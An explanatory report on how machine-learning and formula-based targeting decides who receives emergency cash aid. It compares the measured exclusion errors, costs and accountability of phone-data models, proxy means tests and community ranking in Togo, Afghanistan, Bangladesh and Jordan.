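# Accountability and error when machine learning decides who receives emergency aid

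## How emergency cash is targeted, and what counts as an error

Emergency cash transfers are payments that governments and aid agencies make to people whose livelihoods a pandemic, flood, drought or war has disrupted. Since 2020 several programmes have used algorithmic targeting, which means choosing recipients by a computed score or an automated data check instead of case-by-case judgement. The score comes from a statistical model that estimates how poor each applicant is, while the check compares the application with other records. Applicants whom the model rates as not poor enough, or who fail the check, get nothing. Most of the evidence on errors in algorithmic targeting comes from four programmes. Togo's Novissi programme and a programme that the charity GiveDirectly ran in Bangladesh estimated poverty from mobile phone records. Jordan's Takaful programme and South Africa's Social Relief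 of Distress grant do not use phone records, and there is no public evidence that the South African grant uses a trained model.

### Why programmes ration cash

Emergency programmes ration aid because they don't have enough money to help everyone in need. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, requires $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027 and has warned that millions more will go hungry as funding falls short, according to Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026). Permanent national programmes also fall far short of need. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank book, reports that 34% of people in Ethiopia were poor, while social assistance covered 8% of the population. In Tanzania the figures were 47% and 13%, and Madagascar had more than twenty times as many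 poor people as its programmes served.

Rich countries that want to pay their poorest residents can start with recent income data. Most poor countries lack this data because people there work informally or eat what they grow, and no employer or tax office records what they earn. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, adds that earnings fluctuate, so even a correct figure soon becomes outdated.

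The substitutes are often missing, expensive or out of date. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) noted that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years, and that Togo's last one, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the standard household surveys costs $1.5 to 2 million per country per year, and that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is worst. Some states keep a social registry, a database of households and their circumstances that officials use to decide who qualifies for programmes. But many governments rely on databases that are five to eight years old, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by the research network J-PAL, so a family that lost its income last month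 is still recorded as it was years ago.

Making new visits to every household is slow and expensive. J-PAL estimates that screening usually costs $10 to $50 per household. Novissi's rural phase had a budget of $4 million and 154,238 registrants. If each registrant had come from a separate household, screening them all at those rates would have cost between $1.5 million and $7.7 million.

### Ways of choosing recipients

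The simplest method is to choose by area, paying everyone in the poorest districts or in those a disaster has struck. In Somalia, the World Food Programme cannot reach all 6 million hungry people, so it uses AI tools to decide which areas to supply before conditions worsen, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). Choosing by area is quick, but poor families in better-off districts get nothing.

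Programmes can also choose recipients by occupation. The first phase of Togo's Novissi programme paid informal workers around the capital because lockdown had stopped their work. Informal work is a sensible proxy for sudden loss of income but a weak one for poverty, since the poorest Togolese are mostly farmers.

A proxy means test is a poverty score computed from a short household survey on assets, housing and family make-up. Analysts take a detailed survey that includes household consumption, find the few items that best predict consumption, and give each a weight, so that interviewers later need to collect only those items. The version that Aiken and colleagues built for Togo used twelve items and explained about 48% of the variation in consumption, within the range of 41 to 66% for national tests in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica. Roughly half of the variation stays unexplained even if field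 staff make no mistakes.

In community-based targeting, residents meet and rank the households in their neighbourhood by need. According to World Bank training slides, the method draws on local knowledge and has a low official cost, but it takes up residents' time, can entrench existing patterns of exclusion and may not scale quickly. It also suits villages better than cities, where people may not know their neighbours.

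Phone-based targeting uses machine learning to predict a poverty score from phone records. These are mainly call detail records, an operator's log of who contacted whom, when and through which tower, without the content. In Togo the researchers also had records of data use and mobile money. They interviewed 8,915 subscribers to measure their poverty and matched the answers to several hundred features of each person's phone use, such as the number of contacts, the places calls came from and the size of mobile money payments. An algorithm learned which patterns went with poverty, and the researchers used it to score every subscriber in the country. The main attraction of this method in an emergency is that, once the model exists, scoring one more person costs almost nothing.

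South Africa's grant uses a database check, an automated rule that refuses an applicant when another record, such as a bank account, seems to show income. Such checks are based on the ordinary means test, in which officials verify declared income against independent sources. Grosh and colleagues observe that a means test cannot identify the poorest people where most work is informal, though it may rule out the wealthiest.

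### Fixed rules and trained models

A person can be refused aid because of a database check or a phone-based score without any official looking at the case. In public debate, people tend to call both methods "the algorithm", although they fail in different ways.

The database check is a fixed rule written by officials, and anyone who knows it can work out by hand how it treats a given applicant. It goes wrong when the record is false, out of date or somebody else's, or when the rule is a poor indicator of need (the money in the account may be a loan). An algorithm sets a trained model's internal weights by fitting them to survey data, and the score combines hundreds of features, so no simple written rule explains it. A model that uses phone data misclassifies many people even when every phone record is correct, because phone habits are only loosely related to poverty. A proxy means test falls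 between the two. Its weights also come from data, but there are only twelve, so they fit on a page and an official can recompute the result.

Someone wrongly refused because of a database check can often appeal with a document showing that the record is mistaken. No such document exists for a phone-based score, so the applicant has to show that they are poor in some other way, and an official must have the authority to accept that evidence over the score.

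Before a programme can use scores to decide whom to pay, someone must choose a cut-off, the score at which payment stops. The budget usually determines it. Under a quota, the programme ranks applicants from poorest to richest and pays down the list until the money runs out, so whether one person is paid depends on who else applied. Under a fixed threshold, it pays everyone who scores below a set level, so the total cost is uncertain. Novissi's rural phase had enough money to pay 29% of registrants, and Aiken and colleagues evaluated it as a quota.

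### Counting the errors

An exclusion error occurs when the programme refuses someone who meets its definition of need. An inclusion error occurs when it pays someone who does not. Counting either kind of error requires a measure of who is poor that is separate from the programme's decisions. Analysts use a survey measure of poverty, called the reference measure, both to train the model and to count its errors.

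In a hypothetical program with 10,000 applicants, 2,900 are poor by the reference measure, the budget covers 2,900 payments, and the system finds 47% of the poor. Aiken and colleagues estimated these proportions for rural Togo.

| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 1,363 | 1,537 | 2,900 |
| Refused | 1,537 | 5,563 | 7,100 |
| Total | 2,900 | 7,100 | 10,000 |

The usual measures all come from these cells:

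- Recall is the share of poor people whom the system selects: 1,363 of 2,900, or 47%.
- The exclusion error rate is the share of poor people whom it refuses: 1,537 of 2,900, or 53%. It always equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of recipients who are poor: 1,363 of 2,900, or 47%.
- The inclusion error rate is the share of recipients who are not poor: 1,537 of 2,900, or 53%. It always equals one minus precision.
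- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 1,363 plus 5,563, out of 10,000, or 69%.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because this system is 69% accurate yet misses more than half of the poor. A programme that paid nobody would be 71% accurate, because it would correctly exclude all 7,100 people who are not poor. A lottery is a fairer comparison. With the same 2,900 payments, it would reach about 841 poor people. The model reaches 1,363, which is much better than chance but still fewer than half of the poor.

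The two error rates match here because the number of payments equals the number of poor people, and they would match under any model. If there are *P* poor people and *N* payments, and *T* of the payments go to poor people, the programme misses *P* − *T* poor people and pays *N* − *T* people who are not poor. When *N* equals *P*, both errors are the same number divided by the same total, because each payment to someone who is not poor leaves one poor person unpaid. With money for only 1,450 payments, even a perfect system would miss half of the 2,900 poor people. With money for 4,350, a perfect system would reach all of them, but a third of its recipients would not be poor.

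The area under the curve, or AUC, measures targeting accuracy across all cut-offs. Analysts move the cut-off from paying nobody to paying everybody. At each step they plot the share of the poor who would get money against the share of the non-poor who would (47% against 22% in the table), then measure the area under the resulting curve. The area is 0.5 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect ranking. Aiken and colleagues shift the poverty line together with the cut-off, so that the number of poor people always equals the number of payments. AUC is useful for comparing models but less useful for judging a programme, which has one budget and so one cut-off.

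Error rates from different programmes are also hard to compare. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) tells country offices never to tolerate an error rate of 50% or more, on the ground that this would equal random selection. But random selection produces a 50% error rate only in special cases. A lottery's exclusion error rate is the share of people it leaves unpaid, and its inclusion error rate is the share who are not poor; in the table, both are 71%. In the note's worked example, well over half of the people assessed are vulnerable, so a lottery's inclusion error rate would be well under 50%, and the example's rate of 24% is much less impressive than it sounds.

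Error rates also depend on who counts as poor. Phillippe Leite and Priyanka Kanth, in their chapter of *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, advise analysts to use the programme's own eligibility threshold, not a more generous definition of poverty. Otherwise, in a country where 40% of people are poor, a programme that reaches exactly the poorest 10% has an exclusion error rate of 75%. The advice is sound for judging a method, but it can hide a lot of need. In the rural Togo survey, 76% of respondents fell below the international line of $1.90 a day. Among 10,000 such applicants, 4,700 of the 7,100 in the "not poor" column would be poor by that line. WFP calls people whom a programme leaves out for lack of funds "excluded by design". It doesn't count them in the error rate but asks offices to report their number separately, which seems the least a programme should do.

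The error counts also don't reflect how badly off a missed person is. Grosh and colleagues point out that confusing someone at the 19th percentile of the welfare distribution with someone at the 21st counts as much as confusing the 5th with the 60th, though the first mistake is common and nearly harmless. The table also omits people who never enter the data, which Pritadrajati gives as one reason why predictive accuracy is a poor measure of better targeting.

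### Who bears each error, and who notices

An exclusion error denies a person in need the whole payment. An inclusion error does not harm its recipient but uses up money, and whether it also hurts the poor depends on how tight the budget is. If the budget cannot cover all the poor, Grosh and colleagues explain, each payment to someone better off displaces a poor person. If it can cover them all with money to spare, they note that cutting inclusion errors saves funds but does not by itself reach anyone who was missed.

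Officials can also find people who were wrongly paid more easily than people who were wrongly refused. Everyone wrongly paid is on the programme's payment list, so an auditor can draw a sample and visit. Finding those wrongly refused takes a survey of non-recipients, who are scattered through the rest of the population. WFP says that including non-recipients can add significantly to the cost of monitoring, and that an office that leaves them out can calculate only the inclusion error when it checks how its criteria were applied. Officials who leave them out to save money will therefore know very little about the people they wrongly refused.

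### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions among those consequences. For emergency cash, the actor is the ministry or agency that decides who gets money, whatever software it uses, and the forum may be an appeal body, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Accountability then means that the ministry or agency must explain a refusal, correct it if it is wrong, and bear consequences for the error.

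Three related terms cover parts of this. Transparency means publishing how a system decides and how often it errs. Bovens treats it as only a precondition of accountability, because publishing something doesn't oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it changed. An audit examines the programme as a whole, and can reveal that it missed 1,537 poor people without getting any of them paid. Bovens notes that audit offices and ombudsmen can usually only expose problems and recommend changes, and must rely on parliament to compel action.

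## Measured errors in Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh

Researchers have measured the errors of phone-based targeting in detail in Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh. Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock worked on all three studies, which used nearly the same technique but defined poverty differently. An exclusion error of 53% in one country is therefore not directly comparable with 58% in another.

### How Novissi chose people in rural Togo

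Togo's Novissi programme began in April 2020, and its first phase paid about 510,000 people in and around Lomé, the capital. When that phase ended, the government worked with GiveDirectly and a team of academic researchers to reach the rural poor. According to J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, the government wanted to favour the poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, and the poorest people within them, but it had no data that could identify either.

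To find the cantons, Aiken and colleagues used published estimates of the relative wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. A model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The researchers averaged the squares within each of the 397 cantons, weighting them by population, and the programme took the poorest 100. The estimates are rough. Their correlation with consumption in a national household survey was 0.57 across cantons, and that survey interviewed too few people per canton to check them reliably.

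The researchers used the phone-based score, trained on the survey of 8,915 subscribers, to identify people for aid. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers whose phone records suggested they lived in eligible cantons, and spent about 40 minutes on each interview. Only 35% of the numbers drawn led to a completed interview, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for nonresponse. Recording everything a household consumes was not feasible by phone, so interviewers collected the twelve items needed for the proxy means test, and the researchers used its score as the measure of poverty.

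Both of the country's mobile operators supplied records for March to September 2020. The researchers computed up to 1,042 features per subscriber from these records and fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its predictions correlated at 0.41 with the proxy means test. Much of this correlation came from geography, since a model that used only the number and share of calls people placed in each prefecture, a larger unit than the canton, reached 0.35.

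Registration opened in November 2020. Applicants could dial in from any basic phone but needed a voter card from one of the 100 cantons. Only those whose poverty score fell below the cut-off received mobile money. The budget covered 29% of registrants, so most would have been refused even if the model had made no errors.

### The errors of the Togo model

To count errors, Aiken and colleagues trained the model on part of the survey sample and scored the people they had left out, repeating this until everyone had a score from a model trained without their answers. They then simulated paying the 29% with the lowest scores and checked how many were among the poorest 29% by the reference measure. They tested other rules the same way, including those the government had considered.

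They also simulated a hypothetical nationwide programme, using a survey from 2018 and 2019. Interviewers spent about three hours with each household and recorded its spending on more than 200 items, so the reference measure is consumption itself. The simulation covers only the 4,171 of the 6,171 surveyed households that had given a phone number matching the operators' records.

The table gives the exclusion error rate and the AUC for each method. Aiken and colleagues could not test the last two in the rural sample because the phone survey had not collected the necessary data.

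| Method | Rural exclusion error | Rural AUC | National exclusion error | National AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 0.61 | 48% | 0.69 |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 0.64 | 55% | 0.66 |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 0.59 | 52% | 0.68 |
| Lowest phone spending first | 68% | 0.57 | 60% | 0.63 |
| Lottery | 70% | 0.50 | 71% | 0.50 |
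| Informal workers first | 78% | 0.45 | 76% | 0.46 |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 0.55 | 46% | 0.75 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | no data | 40% | 0.81 |
| Proxy means test | no data | no data | 37% | 0.85 |

In the rural sample, the phone model did better than every other method Togo could have used in 2020. Those alternatives missed 59% to 78% of the poor, and the two geographic rules had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.64. The rule from Novissi's first phase, which favoured informal workers, did worse than a lottery because it ranked farmers, the poorest group, last.

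The national results are less favorable to the model. A rule that pays agricultural workers first missed 48% of the poor, while the model missed 50%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the two are effectively tied, but the rule needs no phone records and is easy to understand. It works because farm workers are the poorest occupational group and made up 29% of the national sample, exactly the share that the simulated budget covers. In the rural sample, farm workers made up 41% of respondents, so aid had to be allocated among them at random, and the phone model beat the rule by six points.

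The proxy means test was clearly better than both, missing 37%. That is close to a best case, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, and formulas lose accuracy as they age. But the phone model also had the advantage of fresh training data.

The study's headline result is that the model reduces exclusion errors by 4 to 21%. These are relative reductions, and they compare the model only with the two geographic rules. The 4% comes from the national simulation, where the model misses 50% of the poor instead of 52%, and the 21% from the simulation on the rural sample, where it misses 53% instead of 67%.

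The rural error rates also depend on a weak reference measure. The proxy means test only estimates consumption, and a version that the researchers built for rural areas alone explained only 17% of the variation in consumption there, against about half for the national version. The model's recall of 47% means that it identifies 47% of the people whom a twelve-item formula rates as poorest, some of whom are not the people who consume least. In the national simulation, every method looked more accurate when the researchers used a proxy means test as the reference instead of consumption, so the true rural exclusion error, measured against consumption, is probably above 53%.

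Geography may also make the phone model look more accurate than it is. A person's prefecture is an important component of the proxy means test, and the phone model relies heavily on where people make their calls. Aiken and colleagues suspect that this overlap partly explains why choosing recipients by prefecture worked better than choosing by canton in the rural sample, and it could have helped the phone model in the same way. They had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 to get a single reference measure, but postponed it indefinitely when Covid-19 cases rose again.

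One result points the other way. Among poor respondents who held a voter card and had managed to register, the model found 61%, not 47%. Poor people who register may also tend to have low phone-based scores, or the model may be better at recognising poverty among the kind of people who hear about a programme and get through its sign-up menu. In either case, the 53% describes poor phone users in the region, and the error among actual applicants may have been lower. (People without a phone appear in neither figure.)

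### Afghanistan: predicting the choices of villagers and field staff

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2020) tested phone data against the selection people had already made for the Afghan government's Targeting the Ultra-Poor programme. The programme, which was not emergency aid, gave each recipient household a package worth $1,688, including a productive asset, cash and training. Residents of each village first ranked households by wealth. Staff then visited the households ranked poorest and checked six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income, or depending on begging or women's domestic work. Households that met at least three criteria qualified as ultra-poor, and about 6% of households in the study villages did.

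The researchers took this selection as their reference measure. They had survey data on 2,814 households in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province, but they had phone records from only one operator and could match only 535 households to them. The survey deliberately included extra ultra-poor households. Ultra-poor households made up 27% of the 535, so the simulated programme had places for 27%. A lottery would have selected 27% of the ultra-poor. The phone model selected 42%, a ranking by consumption 45%, and a ranking by an index of household assets 49%. A model that combined all three selected 55%.

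Because the sample is so small, each of these figures has a standard deviation of about four points, and the order of phone data, consumption and assets is uncertain. The comparison also slightly favours the phone data, because the researchers trained the phone model to predict the programme's own selection but did not train the consumption and asset rankings. A trained version of the asset measure did a little better.

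Selecting Afghan households by consumption, the reference measure in Bangladesh and in Togo's national simulation, finds fewer than half of those that villagers and staff chose, so the programme's choices were based on something other than low spending. A phone model that misses 58% of the chosen households does not necessarily miss 58% of the households that consume least. There is also no reason to think it would do better at finding the lowest consumers, because models that the researchers trained to predict consumption directly performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the villages were too uniform, since even the better-off households were quite poor.

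The three measures also made different mistakes. The households missed by the phone model and those missed by the asset index overlapped about as much as they would by chance. This is why combining them helped, and it suggests that a programme with some survey data could use phone records to find some of the people the survey misses.

All 535 households had phones, but in the full survey only 72% of ultra-poor households did, compared with 88% of the others. Aiken and colleagues therefore added the 472 surveyed households without a phone, weighted the sample to resemble the villages, and tested two rules for the phoneless households. Paying them first gave an AUC of 0.68, not far below the asset index's 0.72. Paying them last gave 0.51, about the same as a lottery.

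The first rule looks better by this measure than it would be in practice. About 5.5% of households in the weighted sample were ultra-poor, so the simulated programme had places for that share, but 16% of households had no phone. If phoneless households come first, every place goes to one of them at random and the model selects nobody. Recall was 11% under this rule and 12% under the other, compared with 5% for a lottery and 15% for selection by consumption. With so few places, every method missed more than 80% of the ultra-poor.

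When the researchers added the phone owners whose records they could not match, many of whom used other networks, the AUC fell to about 0.5 under both rules. A programme that uses phone data therefore needs the cooperation of every large operator. Both operators in Togo cooperated, as did all four in the Bangladesh programme's area.

### Bangladesh: phone data, a survey and village meetings

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) directly compared phone-based targeting, a proxy means test and community-based targeting, which they believe no one had done before. The programme they studied covered three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees. GiveDirectly and the government wanted to pay the poorest 21% of households in the local communities.

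In early 2023 interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and collected their phone numbers. They then surveyed a random sample of 5,006 in detail to measure consumption per person. GiveDirectly used the phone model to choose 22,000 households and paid each 30,000 taka, about $300. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a set of slides on the same project by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, adds that the money came in five monthly payments from January 2024 and that the 4% of households without a phone were ineligible.

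For the comparison, the researchers trained a phone model with 1,578 features and a proxy means test with 45 household characteristics. They trained each on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest. For community-based targeting, they followed the procedure of BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents wrote each household on its own index card and arranged the cards along a string from poorest to richest. Residents knew that the households ranked in the poorest fifth would receive a small payment.

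The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households (AUC 0.82), the phone model 32% (0.61) and the village meetings 26% (0.58). A lottery would have found 21%. Choosing by area, which had done moderately well in Togo, found only 24% here.

At a precision of 32%, about 15,000 of the 22,000 households that GiveDirectly paid would have been outside the poorest 21%. Many of them were still poor by most standards. Average consumption in the area was about $6.50 per person per day after adjusting for local prices, and the cut-off for the poorest 21% was about $4.

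The phone model did much worse in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, than in Togo's national simulation, where it identified 50% of the poor. Part of the gap arises because the Togo simulation gave aid to 29% of people and the Bangladesh test to 21%, and a larger programme reaches more of the poor even if it chooses recipients by lottery. Aiken and colleagues give two further reasons. Wealth varies less within a small area like Cox's Bazar than across a whole country, and the Bangladesh test included the 6% of households with no usable phone records and ranked them last, while the Togo test left such households out. Phone data also predicted consumption only weakly in Bangladesh, where the best single predictor, the average phone credit top-up, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption.

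In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the survey-based proxy means test did not help. The combination found 50% of the poor, while the test alone found 52%. In Afghanistan, adding phone data did help, possibly because the reference measure was different. The researchers in Bangladesh trained the test to predict consumption and then judged it by consumption, which left little for phone records to add. In Afghanistan the reference was the programme's own choices, which neither assets nor consumption came close to reproducing.

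The low score of the village meetings also reflects the choice of reference measure. The organisers had asked residents to rank households by socio-economic status, not consumption, and residents favoured widows and widowers more than the phone model or the proxy means test did. When the researchers used households' own assessment of their poverty as the reference, the three methods scored almost the same, with the proxy means test at 29%, the meetings at 27% and the phone model at 26%.

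Residents preferred the meetings. In a follow-up survey of 1,100 households, 79% thought the selection at the meetings was fair, compared with 45% for the phone-based selection. Other differences between the programmes make this comparison less reliable. The phone-based programme paid about $300 and the meeting-based one about $9, the payments came months apart, and the organisers had explained almost nothing about the phone method. Respondents mostly said they had no idea how the phone-based programme chose people.

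### When cheap screening is worth its errors

The more a programme spends on finding the poor, the less it has left to give them. The proxy means test in Bangladesh cost $1.25 per household, plus $6,300 for training and equipment. The village meetings cost $2.33 per household, plus $19,300. Scoring one more household from phone records cost almost nothing. The phone model and the proxy means test both also needed training data from a detailed survey, which cost $46,600.

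To weigh cost against accuracy, Aiken and colleagues compare how much each method would raise the well-being of the whole population. They assume that a household's well-being depends on its consumption *c* according to the formula *c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ), with σ set at 3. Under this formula an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*³, so it does eight times as much good for a household that consumes half as much as another. They add up well-being across all households with no programme (*V*₀), under method *m* (*V*ₘ), and under a perfect, free method (*V*\*). The method's score is the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

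(*V*ₘ − *V*₀) / (*V*\* − *V*₀)

The next table applies this to a programme like the one in Bangladesh, with $5 million for 21,000 recipients among 100,000 households.

| Method | Screening cost | Payment per recipient | Share of poor reached | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | $177,900 | $229 | 52% | 58.5% |
| Phone model | $46,600 | $236 | 32% | 45.1% |
| Village meetings | $252,300 | $226 | 26% | 38.8% |

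A lottery achieves 32.6% of the possible gain. The household survey was the better choice for this programme because it would have reached 20 more of every 100 poor households and reduced each payment by only $7.

For Togo, the same calculation slightly favours the phone model, which achieves 68.1% of the possible gain, compared with 65.7% for a proxy means test. The researchers assume a budget of about $5 million for 207,000 households, so there is half as much money per household screened, and the phone model was more accurate there. However, they put the price of a proxy means test at $4.00 per household, while their total of $311,650 matches a price of $1.25. At $4.00, the total would be about $881,000 and the phone model's lead would be wider.

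The choice therefore depends largely on the programme's budget per household screened. With the Bangladesh data, phone-based targeting is better when this budget is below $4, if a proxy means test costs $1.25 per household. If the test costs $4.00, the median in published studies, the threshold rises to $15. With the Togo data, the thresholds are $31 and $51. They are much higher because the survey's accuracy advantage over the phone model was smaller in Togo, where it justified spending only 4 to 8% of the budget on the survey, compared with up to about 30% in Bangladesh.

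Aiken and colleagues then applied the higher threshold from each country to the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. In 66 of them, the proxy means test was better on both sets of figures. In ten, including Togo, Madagascar and Somalia, phone-based targeting was better on both. In the other 19, the better method depended on which country's figures they used. Togo's regular budget was $1.26 per household, less than many surveys would cost.

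These thresholds probably favour phone data too much, because the Togo figures leave out households without usable phone records, which a phone-based programme would miss. The assumption that screening by phone costs nothing extra also may not always hold. In Bangladesh, interviewers visited all 106,000 households to register them and collect phone numbers. Each visit lasted about 15 minutes, roughly as long as a proxy means test. In the Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues note that asking each household in person for consent to use its phone records would cost nearly as much as a proxy means test. Phone screening offers a real saving only where people can register and consent remotely. Novissi's applicants registered that way.

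The cost of a household visit matters just as much. At the Bangladesh programme's budget of $50 per household, phone-based targeting would have been the better choice only if a proxy means test cost more than about $14. The highest cost in the study's review of published figures was $9.50, but J-PAL's general estimate for screening is $10 to $50. Governments in countries with bad roads or active fighting could well face the higher figures, and may not be able to send interviewers at all.

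### Who measured the errors, and how

The ranking of methods is fairly consistent across the three countries. Phone-based targeting usually beats crude rules such as choosing by area, though simply prioritising farm workers did as well across Togo. It does worse than a fresh household survey, by a wide margin in Bangladesh and a small, uncertain one in Afghanistan, but it is cheaper at scale. That matters most when a programme has only a few dollars for each household it must screen.

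All of this evidence comes from people who helped to design the systems. In *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting*, the working-paper version of the Togo study, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021) thank a Togolese minister and GiveDirectly's staff as partners and list Google.org and the World Bank among their funders. They state that they kept full intellectual freedom, and they published results that weaken the case for their own method, such as the success of the farm-worker rule.

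A bigger limitation is that the error rates come from simulations on survey samples. The Bangladesh figures are the closest to a field count because the researchers measured consumption in a random sample of the households the programme had listed, but they scored those households with models they had trained for the test. In all three countries, the researchers did not count wrongful refusals by going back to people whom a programme had turned down and measuring how poor they were.

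## Why prediction misses so many, and whether to pay more people instead

No method that researchers tested in Togo, Afghanistan or Bangladesh found as many as two-thirds of the people it was meant to identify. The main reasons are that the available data reveal little about how poor a particular person is, models and records go out of date, and the survey measures used as proxies for need capture only part of it. A government can invest in a better model, or it can keep the current one and pay more people so that fewer of the poor are excluded. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), a report on Jordan's Takaful programme, goes further and calls on governments to stop ranking people by estimated poverty.

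### A weak signal

How many poor people a programme finds depends on how closely its scores follow real poverty and on how many people it can pay. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, put this into a formula:

recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*α*), Φ⁻¹(*β*); *ρ*) / *β*

- *α* is the share of applicants whom the programme can pay.
- *β* is the share of applicants who count as poor.
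- *ρ* is the correlation between the predicted and the true level of welfare. It is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.29) is −0.55, because 29% of a normally distributed population lies more than 0.55 standard deviations below the average.
- Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation *ρ* both fall below the given positions.

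Φ₂ gives the share of all applicants who are poor and selected, and dividing it by *β* gives the share of the poor who are selected. The formula assumes that welfare and the prediction errors follow bell curves and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. It also works when the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, as it roughly does in many countries.

In Togo's national simulation, the programme paid 29% of people and looked for the poorest 29%, so *α* and *β* are both 0.29. The phone model's correlation with consumption was 0.45. Φ₂ is then 0.142, and 0.142 divided by 0.29 is 49%. Aiken and colleagues measured 50%. The formula does about as well for the other methods they tested:

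| Method in Togo | Correlation | Recall by the formula | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model, rural | 0.38 | 46% | 47% |
| Phone model, national | 0.45 | 49% | 50% |
| Index of household assets, national | 0.51 | 52% | 54% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard, national | 0.63 | 59% | 60% |
| Proxy means test, national | 0.72 | 64% | 63% |

These are correlations between people's ranks, but the formula strictly requires ordinary correlations. For the phone model, those are 0.41 and 0.46, which give 47% and 49%.

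The close fit means that any score with a correlation of 0.45 would miss about half of the poor at this budget, so Togo's high exclusion error doesn't point to a fault in the software. By the same formula, a programme would need a correlation of about 0.91 to find 80% of the poor with the same number of payments, which means explaining 83% of the variation in welfare. Togo's phone model explained about 20%, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe as typical of systems now in use.

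### Models and records go out of date

The Togo figures come from a freshly trained model. To see how much a delay would reduce accuracy, Aiken and colleagues trained another model on the national survey of 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 7,064 people from the 2020 phone survey. They ran it once with current phone records and once with records from 2019.

When the model or data was about 18 months out of date, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points (4 to 6%), and precision and recall fell by 5 to 7 points (10 to 14%). This loss is nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over choosing recipients by area. Some of it may not be due to age, because the older survey was nationwide and in person, while the newer one covered poor rural cantons by phone. A programme that relied on 2019 phone records also could not have scored about 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey, because they were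 not on the network in 2019.

A government would like to have a model ready before a disaster, but the disaster changes people's incomes and how they use their phones, so the model needs a new survey when interviewers find it hardest to work.

### Measuring lasting poverty when the problem is a sudden loss

Novissi's rural model was trained to predict the score of a proxy means test, which explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The model's predictions therefore carry the test's errors as well as its own. The phone score had a correlation of 0.41 with the test, and the test had a correlation of about 0.69 with consumption. If phone records contain no information about consumption beyond what the test's twelve items capture, the phone score's correlation with consumption is 0.41 × 0.69, or about 0.28. Recall would then be roughly 41% instead of 47%. True recall could be higher,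 since phone use may reflect some spending that the twelve items miss.

The proxy means test also isn't designed to detect a sudden loss of income. The items it measures change slowly, and the researchers set its weights using data from before the pandemic. A trader who lost all her customers in the lockdown still had the same family and belongings, so her score hardly changed. The phone records from 2020 may well have contained signs of the shock, but the algorithm kept only the patterns that predicted the proxy means test.

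The published error rates therefore measure how well the programme found the long-term poor, the group the government had asked it to target, but not how well it found people made poor by the pandemic.

### How Takaful ranks families in Jordan

Takaful also has an ageing formula and a narrow measure of need, though it uses no phone records. Jordan's welfare agency, the National Aid Fund, launched it in 2019 with World Bank support. During the pandemic the Fund used Takaful for emergency payments, first to 237,000 households for three months and then to 160,000 for a year. In 2022 the government merged it with an older programme to form the Unified Cash Transfer, which many people still call Takaful.

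The head of the household fills in an online form, and a national registry linked to 37 government agencies supplies most of the data. The Fund then screens applicants in two stages. It first checks basic eligibility. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household must not work for the state or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. A family cannot qualify if it owns a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231).

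In the second stage, a formula estimates income from 57 indicators, which include housing, health, education, assets, family size, location, and electricity and water use. The Fund ranks the families and pays the poorest first until the places run out. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, describe the formula used in 2022 as a proxy means test with one addition:

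income per person = the higher of estimated and reported income / household size

The budget set the cut-off at 119.2 dinars (about $168) per person per month. Both income figures contain errors, and the formula always uses the higher one. This reduces inclusion errors but increases exclusion errors. An applicant whose income the model overestimates gains nothing by reporting the true, lower figure.

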